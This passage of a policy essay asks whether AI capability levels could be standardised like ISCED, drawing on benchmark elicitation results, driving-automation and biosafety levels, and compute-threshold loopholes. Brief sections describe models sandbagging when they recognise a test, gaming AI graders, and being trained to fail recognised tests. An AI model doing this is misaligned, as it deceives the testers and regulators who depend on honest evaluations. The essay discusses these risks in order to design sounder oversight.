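Pistillo suggests that AI companies start by agreeing on a list through the Frontier Model Forum. Official standards bodies, preferably international ones such as ISO, would then turn the list into a standard that companies and lawmakers could refer to in their own rules. As with ISCED, each company could keep its own framework and still report against the same list.

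The list would have to be right about which skills are necessary. Anterola and colleagues' work on biology shows why this is difficult. If an attacker can get round a stage by another route, a model that lacks the skill for one route may still be dangerous. Conversely, a model with every skill on the list may fail to combine them. Success in each part is therefore good grounds for a warning, but testers would still need to test the model on the whole task before concluding that it had reached the higher level.

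Once such a standard exists, a regulator could adopt it by reference. Pistillo's paper points to only an initial sketch, which covers scheming (when a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend). Each of the other dangers would need its own list, and someone would have to revise the lists as researchers learned more.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a common measure that doesn't require a list of dangers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity,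 known as loss.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures and proposed common limits on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had improved, by some agreed standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Improvements in training methods can be large, and perplexity reflects them while a count of training operations does not. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, including some that were the most capable of their time. That is below California's threshold for a frontier model.

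The main problem is that perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A regulator that looked only at perplexity would have treated the two models as almost the same.

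Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies that could not improve pretraining would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose. Kaplan still offered to work with other companies on shared measures.

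Different companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare directly, because models divide text into tokens in different ways. One model may make a single prediction for a word that another predicts in two parts. Scores also depend on which text the testers choose, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the choice of text is a manageable problem, because an independent body could test every company's models on the same text. The scores would also have to account for differences in tokens, for instance by measuring prediction per character.

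Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. They give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could inspect the training data and methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, provided an independent third party judges whether companies comply.

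A perplexity score also doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. Nobody has published a reliable table that matches scores to abilities such as writing working exploits, and reinforcement learning could make one out of date. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to report perplexity alongside training compute, to help it decide which models to test first. It would then need capability tests to find out whether those models require safeguards.

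## Would different testers place the same model at the same level?

A capability threshold specifies which ability to test for, but usually not how much effort testers should put into finding it. Two testers can agree on the wording, test the same model honestly and still put it at different levels because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. ISCED has less of this problem, because two statisticians who look up the length of the same German apprenticeship should find the same number.

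Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability, including the choice of prompts, tools and computing budget. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting, tools and the other software they work with. A test therefore always measures the model together with its setup. PIAAC could compare adults' skills across countries because the adults all took a common test. AI testers would need both a common test and a common way of running it.

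### One model on both sides of a line

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation made to test AI reasoning. A model gets no instructions and has to work out each game's rules and goal by making moves. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. The test shows unusually clearly how much the setup can affect a model's score, though it does not measure danger.

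*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 70.3 per cent with another. If a regulator required extra safeguards for every model scoring above 80 per cent, whether Astra needed them would depend on which setup the tester used.

The two setups use different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what information it keeps between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" uses memory features the developer designed for its model. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

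OpenAI had pointed out these features in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn, with a shrinking record of what it had tried. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text the model produced to about a sixth.

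OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize found large gains in its own tests too:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All three models score below an 80 per cent threshold in one column and above it in the other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with the standard harness, so a regulator using that column would put extra duties only on Anthropic.

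Both columns are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. For a safety threshold, the adapter score is usually more relevant, because people who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to minimal software. But using adapters gives each company's model a different test environment, which makes it harder to tell whether a high score comes from the model or the software.

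### Computing budget and tools

Testers also choose how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings with each harness (costs are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
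| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The choice of effort changes the score by up to 45 percentage points with the standard harness but by about three with the adapter. A tester who had tried only the adapter could reasonably think that effort hardly mattered.

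Setting the same spending limit for every tester would not solve this. The maximum-effort run was the cheapest with both harnesses, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves. With the standard harness, only that run would have finished under a $30,000 limit. Token limits have a similar problem, since the UK's AI Security Institute found that models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

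Tools can make an even larger difference. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people it tested couldn't run code.

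Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness and 30.16 per cent without it. This is a vendor's own result, so it is weaker evidence than a test by ARC Prize. If it is correct, a new harness alone can move a model from far below an 80 per cent threshold to far above it. A level that was correct at a model's release could therefore be wrong a few months later, once someone had written better software for the model.

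### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who used only the public versions would get fewer useful answers from Astra, and might wrongly conclude that it was the less capable model.

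OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who repeatedly asks the model to break into computers could plausibly be flagged this way, so two testers might get different answers from the same public model.

Tests with safeguards off are the better guide to a model's capability level. Tests with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer could get, which matters for deciding whether to release the model. Outsiders generally need the developer's help to test a model with safeguards off. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant this sort of access through individual contracts, and can substantially influence what testers examine, when they examine it, and what they may publish.

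### Small numbers of runs

Models do not give the same answer every time, and long tests are expensive to repeat. For example, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, while an earlier version succeeded three times.

The newer version may well be better. But if both versions had the same 45 per cent chance of success, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The article also lists three successes in ten for GPT-5.5, while Anterola and colleagues list two. Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so two testers could believe they were testing the same model when they had different versions.

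Suppose a model reaches a level if it succeeds in at least half of its runs, and its true success rate is 60 per cent. Two testers who each do ten runs would disagree about its level 28 per cent of the time, even with identical setups. With 100 runs each, they would disagree about 3 per cent of the time. More runs would not help with a model whose true rate is exactly 50 per cent, but they reduce the number of models close enough to 50 per cent for testers to disagree often.

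### Questions a model has seen before

A model can do well on a test because its training data included the questions or answers. The best protection is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an earlier version of the test, explains that the organisers report top scores only for private and semi-private tasks, to reduce the risk that models have seen the tasks or that developers have tuned systems to them.

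Secrecy makes it harder for other testers to repeat a result. Another approach is to keep writing new questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flawed software, but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Two testers could both report using ExploitBench and get scores 61 points apart because they used different versions.

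The rebuilt test may also be harder, since its makers wanted one that could still distinguish between strong models, so memory may not explain the whole difference. A tester could check by comparing the model's scores on flaws of similar difficulty from just before and just after the end of its training data. If the model scored much lower on the later flaws, it had probably benefited from having seen the earlier ones.

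The problem extends beyond cyber tests. Astra 6.2 recently set a record on a test of judgement about which experiments to run. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that leaked material contributed to the score.

### When a model recognises a test

Some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might follow rules during a test that it would break elsewhere. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it could. For a capability threshold, sandbagging is the more serious problem, because it can put a dangerous model at too low a level.

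Mowshowitz warns about sandbagging by GPT-6.2 Astra, and also considers the model very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. These are a commentator's judgements, based partly on users' reports, and measuring either effect would take a controlled experiment. A tester who relied on an AI grader might place the model too high, while one whose test led it to hold back might place it too low.

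Testers can place the same model at different levels even if they use the same questions. One might build a simulated company with years of plausible emails, and another a bare network of machines called "target1" and "target2". A model could recognise the second as a test much more easily, and might then hold back. Extra computing power and better tools would not necessarily fix this, since a model can hold back regardless of the resources it is given.

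As a partial check, testers can give the model the same task in an obvious test and a realistic one, then compare the results. A large gap would be a reason not to rely on the lower score. A small gap is less informative, because the model might have recognised both as tests. ARC-AGI-3 takes the simpler precaution of not telling models how it will score them.

### Joint tests by governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. Testers from American, British and Singaporean government institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without making things up, and its performance in several languages.

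In a larger exercise in early 2025, institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two openly available models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the AI grader's agreement with human reviewers both varied by language. The network called for translations that suited the local culture, more thorough checks on the instructions given to AI graders, and clearer guidelines for human graders.

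The third exercise, later in 2025, moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led tests on cyberattacks. The participants focused more on problems in the methods than on the scores, because agent testing was so new.

These exercises are the closest AI has come to a public trial of whether testers in different countries get the same results, but they were not designed to measure that directly. When a Kenyan team tests a model in Kiswahili and a French team tests it in French, their results could differ because of the language, the translation or the graders. To isolate the effect of the testers, several institutes would have to run the same task in the same language, each choosing its own setup and not seeing the others' results. They could then repeat the test with one agreed setup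 and see how much of the difference disappeared.

### A public check on a "Critical" label

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published evidence about two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, that OpenAI had classified as Critical, its highest cyber rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify either by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

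The institute's report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a test on its hardest simulated company network, which was designed to be well defended, with no way in deliberately left open. Both models took over the network without help in every completed run, and did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks had a median cost of $168, so a small budget would not have kept the model below the Critical threshold. The institute concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both models.

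Several conditions limit the finding:

- OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test measured ability and not what a customer could get the models to do.
- Nobody was defending the network during the attack. A real company might have noticed the intruder and cut off its access.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.
- The result covers completed runs, so a reader also needs to know how many runs stopped early, and why.

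A test on one simulated network also cannot show that a model could break into "many" real systems. It is closer to the other part of OpenAI's definition, which covers attacking a hardened target when given a broad goal.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. A reader could conclude from this paper that the model falls short of Critical, and from the UK report that it qualifies.

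The two findings may both be right. OpenAI's definition uses the term "hardened" and Irregular's uses "fully hardened", but neither term specifies which defences a target must have. Irregular also found almost no improvement in avoiding detection, where Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51. That ability would have mattered little in the UK test, which had no active defenders. With defenders present, the gap between the two models might have been much smaller.

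The UK result is still valuable because OpenAI had defined the level and applied it to its own models, and a public body with no product to sell then ran its own test and broadly agreed. For the reasons above, the result gives more support to the claim that the models are far more capable than Sol than to the claim that they meet every part of the definition.

### What would make results comparable?

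A reporting standard is the easiest place to start. For each result, testers would report the exact model version, the harness and tools, the reasoning effort and token limit, the number of runs (including failed ones), and whether safeguards were on. They would also report what they had done to rule out leaked questions and sandbagging. Readers could then at least see why two scores differed.

ARC Prize already does some of this for one test. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates results from the two harnesses, and the organisation has promised to keep publishing both with clear labels. Brundage and colleagues propose something broader for safety audits. Reports would follow a standard structure and state the conditions under which each finding remains valid, and a finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. For a capability level, the release of a much better harness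 could be one such change.

Brundage and colleagues would also grade the audits on a four-level scale, by how much an auditor could check without taking the company's word for it. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the two highest as not yet feasible.

If every tester ran the same few older models as well as the new one, these reference models would show how much the testers' results differ, much as laboratories weigh a standard object to check their scales. This has happened on a small scale in the joint exercises, which used common models, and in tests by the UK institute and Irregular, which both compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol never succeeded in the UK test but averaged 94 per cent on Irregular's individual network attack tasks, against 100 per cent for Astra. Irregular's tasks were too easy to separate the two models, but the UK network was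 hard enough to do so.

A single reference model would not be enough to convert one tester's scores into another's. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score but 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's, so a tester who applied Astra's correction to Gemini would be off by 11 points. Using several reference models of different strengths, from different companies, would better show how large such errors can be.

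Error margins are standard in statistics but rare in AI testing, as Anthropic's biology trials showed. If a model succeeds in six of ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 26 to 88 per cent. If it succeeds in three, the interval is 7 to 65 per cent. These intervals account only for chance, so a full margin would also have to allow for setups the tester did not try.

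With margins this wide, testers need a rule for borderline scores. Suppose the line is at 50 per cent, and one model succeeds in six runs out of ten and another in three. A rule that counts successes would put only the first model over the line. A rule that requires confidence that a model is over the line would exclude both. Both would be included under a rule that excludes a model only when testers are confident it is below the line.

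OpenAI used something like the last of these rules in August, when it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule that level out. This rule is safer for dangerous abilities, but it will sometimes delay a harmless model. It also gives developers a reason to pay for more runs. Thirty successes in 100 would give an interval of about 21 to 40 per cent, putting the second model clearly below the line.

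## What happens when levels carry legal consequences?

Even honest testers can disagree about a model's level, and a developer whose release depends on the result has reason to prefer the lower level. The people who assign ISCED codes face little pressure of this kind, because a new code changes the statistics but not what a school may teach.

Some other numbered levels affect what people are allowed to do. The European Qualifications Framework (EQF) helps universities and employers judge foreign diplomas. Levels of driving automation help determine which cars need a permit, and biosafety levels set precautions for laboratories that handle germs.

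### The European Qualifications Framework

The EU created the European Qualifications Framework (EQF) in 2008 and revised it in 2017. Its eight levels describe learning outcomes, meaning what a person knows and can do after finishing a qualification. Under the *Council Recommendation of 22 May 2017 on the European Qualifications Framework*, someone at level 4 can supervise other people's routine work, and someone at level 5 can manage work in which change is unpredictable. An AI scale would need to be closer to the EQF than to ISCED, because the EQF tries to describe ability directly.

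Each country sorts its own qualifications into national levels, matches those levels to the EQF's eight, and publishes a report with written statements from at least two international experts. An advisory group of governments, employers, unions and others then endorses the report if it meets ten agreed criteria, according to Europass' *The European Qualifications Framework*, an EU guide.

An EQF level can help people explain a diploma abroad, but it gives them no rights. Van der Sanden, Smit and Dashorst (2012) note in *The referencing document of The Dutch National Qualification Framework* that a Dutch qualification at level 6 doesn't entitle its holder to a bachelor's degree, and that reaching one level doesn't guarantee admission to the next. But the label itself can have legal force. Cedefop's *NQF state of play* describes a Dutch law that requires formal diplomas to show their levels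 and allows sanctions against anyone who uses the levels unlawfully.

Even with so little at stake, the Dutch government got into a dispute over the level of one school certificate, the VWO. The VWO prepares pupils for university and is more demanding than the HAVO, a general certificate at level 4. An expert group proposed level 4 for the VWO too, but a government committee recommended level 5, and the minister at first agreed. When the Netherlands presented its report in October 2011, the EQF advisory group strongly objected, fearing that a school certificate at level 5 would cause problems with recognition and admitting students across borders. The minister settled on "4+". Nuffic's *Level of Dutch diplomas* still lists the VWO as 4+ on the Dutch scale and 4 on the European one.

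The outside review stopped one country from raising its certificate's level on its own. But according to van der Sanden and colleagues, the group objected because of what a higher level would lead to, not because of what VWO pupils can do. ISCED puts upper secondary education at level 3, but the Dutch reasoned that it puts school-leaving certificates at level 4, so they seem to have confused two scales with similar numbers.

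The European Commission's *Revision of the European Qualifications Framework* (2016) found more general faults. Most countries had assigned levels to whole blocks of qualifications, such as all upper secondary vocational courses, although the qualifications within a block could vary considerably. Austria, France and Germany had left out their general school-leaving certificates. An international body that wanted its certificate to have a level throughout Europe had to apply to at least 39 national systems, which could give the same certificate different levels.

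Later results were mixed. In the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Council Recommendation of 22 May 2017* (2024), 83 per cent of 121 survey respondents agreed that the EQF had made qualifications more transparent and comparable. Yet only a third of 1,557 qualification holders on the Europass site knew their level. The evaluation could not show that the EQF had directly affected people's mobility or job prospects, and members of the advisory group still thought some countries' levels were not trusted enough.

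### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its document J3016. They run from 0, which is no automation, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. For many laws, the most important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car can reach safety without the driver's help.

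The manufacturer assigns the level. J3016 states that levels reflect the manufacturer's design intent and that no set of tests can conclusively establish them. If one company designs its system for constant supervision and another designs a similar system to drive unsupervised on motorways, the first is level 2 and the second is level 3 or above, though the first might even drive better. SAE levels describe who is responsible for what, and are a poor guide to how well a car drives.

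Lawmakers have attached legal duties to the levels in J3016, although the standard imposes none. California requires a permit to test cars designed for levels 3 to 5 on public roads. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report a wider range of crashes for those levels than for level 2. American carmakers generally certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, while in Europe an authority must approve a type of car before it goes on sale. Germany's authority approved a level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz in 2021.

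Because the duties increase at level 3, companies have a reason to stay at level 2. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars needed a person to monitor them and so were not autonomous under California law. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber's reasoning conflicts with the current version of J3016, under which a prototype of a level 4 system is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises it.

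Tesla's case is harder. In 2020 it told California's motor vehicle department that its feature for driving on city streets was level 2, although it sold the feature as "Full Self-Driving". Customers could therefore use it without Tesla having to follow the state's rules for testing autonomous cars. The label was accurate in that drivers did have to pay attention, but it also left a very capable system under lighter rules than a less capable one whose maker was aiming for a higher level.

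For AI, a level based on intent would be even easier to avoid. A developer could describe a model as a customer service assistant even if it could also break into a company network. Intended use may matter when a government decides which safeguards to require, but it does not determine what the model can do.

### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes usually work at one of four levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. Americans call these biosafety levels and Europeans usually call them containment levels, but the bigger difference between the two systems is their legal basis.

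The main American text is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from two federal health agencies. It is advisory, but the terms of government funding and the rules on certain dangerous pathogens make it binding in practice for many laboratories. A private laboratory that receives no federal money and handles none of those pathogens may have no federal duty to follow it. In the EU, Directive 2000/54/EC sets minimum requirements that every member state must put into law and may make stricter.

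Governments and expert bodies sort pathogens into risk groups. The laboratory then assesses its planned work and chooses a biosafety level, often with a safety committee. Government inspectors check some of the more dangerous work. Setting the level too low can lead to infections, while setting it too high adds cost and can delay useful research.

Biosafety levels, which describe laboratory precautions, use the same 1 to 4 numbering as risk groups, which describe pathogens. This led people to assume that a group 3 pathogen always needed a level 3 laboratory. But the right precautions also depend on the work, since growing large amounts of a virus is riskier than testing a sample for it. The World Health Organization moved away from the four numbered levels in its 2020 laboratory manual, partly because of this confusion. An AI scale could cause the same problem if "level 3" meant both a degree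 of ability and a set of safeguards.

A high level also does not guarantee that the precautions work. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle nearby. The site was licensed at category 4, the highest on Britain's separate scale for animal diseases. The environment ministry issued the licence and inspected the site, but it was also a major customer of one of the laboratories. An official review recommended an independent inspector and a single set of containment rules for human and animal pathogens.

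### How to stay under a compute line

A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute can give AI developers an incentive like Uber's. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could produce a more capable model while keeping its official compute below the threshold.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed fix |
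|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | Extra training may go uncounted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Has an existing model teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Lower the line tenfold, or cover every model taught by a covered one |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parts to a trained model | 20–76% less training compute | Lower the line to a half or a fifth |
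| More inference compute | Lets a model do more calculation for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

The 15 per cent figure for fine-tuning is meant to separate real retraining from minor adjustments. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model's prediction error must fall by about 2 per cent before the improvement stands out from random variation, and that this takes 14.4 per cent more compute. They were mainly concerned with a US executive order, since rescinded. EU and Californian law already count later training, so this loophole is now less important.

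Model reuse is a bigger problem. A developer could train a large "teacher" model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, never release it, and use it to produce training data for a smaller model. The smaller model might reach a similar ability with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, half the EU's threshold. The EU counts computing used to generate artificial training data, but Pistillo and Villalobos find nothing in the AI Act that addresses model reuse itself. Regulators might also never learn about an unreleased teacher.

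New York's law originally covered models made this way. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the state dropped that part in March 2026 when it adopted California's wording, and warns that models with identical capabilities may now face different rules.

Extra inference compute, the computing that a model uses to answer a request, is difficult for regulators for a different reason. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would normally use about 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for each token it produces. If its developer raised that to 10<sup>14</sup>, the model might perform like one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. Its training total would be the same, so a regulator would have to look at how people run the model. The extra compute makes answers much more expensive, which limits its use in a public chatbot but would matter less to a well-funded attacker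 who needed only a few answers.

These savings are rough estimates because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that were not designed to measure them, some on models far smaller than today's. Developers also use all four techniques for ordinary reasons, mainly to save money or improve their products. A model just under the line is therefore weak evidence that anyone was trying to avoid the law, though the line fails in the same way whether or not the developer meant to avoid it.

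Lowering the threshold for everyone would also have drawbacks. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will probably be well behind the frontier by then.

### How to stay under a capability line

A developer could get a low test result without falsifying anything. It could give the model few tokens and basic tools, leave the safeguards on, or test an early version and release a later one. It could also stop testing after three attempts. A model that completes an attack 5 per cent of the time would fail all three in 86 per cent of tests, and the developer could then report truthfully that it had seen no successful attacks.

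Vague thresholds make it easier for a company to conclude that its model falls below them. If the threshold is "meaningful" help to a novice, a company can accept the test scores and still conclude that the help was not meaningful. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that judgement was sincere or just convenient.

A more extreme method would be to train a model to fail tests that it recognises. Carmakers have done something similar. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. The cars had passed official laboratory tests, but outside researchers began to expose the deception when they measured emissions on the road.

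AI developers also have reasons to report high capability. Customers pay for strong models, so companies publish good scores in programming and science, and a model that excelled at programming but failed every hacking test would attract suspicion. Some companies take their own thresholds seriously, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as Critical before it was certain that the model met that threshold. Developers still have an incentive to test weakly, but its strength depends on the company and on how much it would lose if its model were assigned a higher level.

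The danger is greatest when a company decides for itself whether a rule applies to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier New York AI law under which this discretion seems to have led to "widespread null compliance", with few companies visibly complying. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the others were breaking the law or had concluded that it didn't cover them.

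### How to make avoidance harder

One remedy is to use several triggers at once. Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on compute alone and note that measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training, test capabilities after it, and count users only after release. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's test results, its size and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that these measures don't identify.

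A small model taught by a larger one might fall below the compute threshold but still be caught by a hacking test or its number of users. But every added criterion also catches some harmless models. This matters less if compute and user numbers are used only to decide which models to test.

Independent testing addresses weak tests more directly. Outsiders with enough access can repeat a capability test, whereas checking a compute total may require records from whoever runs the data centre. But the testers have to be independent in practice. Pirbright's inspector was a government ministry and still had a conflict of interest, and a private tester that depends on AI developers for its next contract could have one too. Random checks would be especially useful on models that developers report as below a threshold, because that is where developers benefit from a weak test.

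A duty to notify can apply before a model reaches the main threshold. EU law already requires a notice at the compute threshold, and a regulator could also ask for a short one at half that amount of compute, or after a model's first successful attack in a test. Sending a notice takes little effort, so developers would have little reason to avoid it, and the regulator would see if many models were stopping just short of the main threshold. The notice after a successful attack still relies on the developer to run a serious test, so it works best alongside outside checks.

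Countries can also agree on a common minimum, as EU members do for dangerous pathogens. Each country could add stricter rules, but none could exempt developers from the minimum. Anterola and colleagues favour this arrangement for companies. It reduces the benefit of moving to a more lenient country, but only for duties included in the minimum. Countries that refuse to join could still attract developers.

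### If every country attaches different duties

One objection is that shared levels don't help if each country decides for itself what legal consequences they carry. Three countries might agree that a model is at level 3 for cyberattacks, but the first bans its public release, the second requires identity checks, and the third does nothing. The developer still has a reason to move to the third country, and a competitor under stricter rules elsewhere still loses business.

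The objection is right that a common scale would not stop a race to the bottom, because companies compete over the cost of the duties. But it would let the three countries rely on one set of tests instead of three, and it would make clear that they disagree about policy, not about what the model can do. The second country could also apply its identity checks to every level 3 model from abroad, whatever the developer's own government called it.

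Countries have good reasons to attach different duties to the same level. A country with well-defended hospitals and power stations may be able to tolerate a model that would be dangerous elsewhere. Existing schemes allow for this by keeping levels and duties in separate texts. The EQF recommendation leaves access to regulated professions to other EU law, and California can change its rules on self-driving cars without waiting for SAE to revise its levels.

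Separating levels from duties does not stop people from arguing over the levels. Everyone involved in the Dutch dispute knew that an EQF level gave no legal right to a university place, and they still argued about its effect on admissions. Governments and AI companies would have far more reason to argue, since they would know which duties followed from each level. It would still help to have one body assign the level from published criteria and another decide what the developer must do.

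Separating levels from legal duties can also go too far. If no country attached any duty to a level, developers would have little reason to avoid being placed at it, but the classification would give the public little protection. A reasonable compromise would be for all countries to require a few things at the most dangerous levels, such as strong security and outside testing, and for each to decide the rest itself.

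## What would an AI classification built like ISCED look like?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to base AI capability levels on ISCED. Research that involves both AI and ISCED usually applies AI to education data. For example, *Ontology-Aligned Embeddings for Data-Driven Labour Market Analytics* (2025) uses ISCED codes to describe qualifications and adds two new codes to separate forms of vocational training.

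The closest precedent is probably *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which gives AI systems grades from 0 to 6 and compares these grades with undergraduate, master's and doctoral degrees. The grades depend on a system's design, such as whether it can store knowledge, add to it and share it with other systems. Two chatbots of the same design could therefore have the same grade even if only one could break into a company network.

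Policymakers have asked for something similar, though without mentioning schools. Pistillo quotes a draft of the EU Code of Practice that asked companies to define their risk tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The UK government recommended thresholds clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one.

The scheme described here illustrates how such a scale could work. Its levels, codes and numerical limits are invented, and no company or government uses them. The test results and costs of real models come from the sources named.

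### What corresponds to what

| ISCED | AI classification | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Education programme | One version of a model, with its tools | A programme can stay the same for years |
| Field of study, such as law | Risk domain, such as cyberattacks | A model has a level in every domain at once |
| Years of schooling | Training compute | Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability |
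| Completion of the level below | Success in tests for the level below | A model can pass a hard test and fail an easier one |
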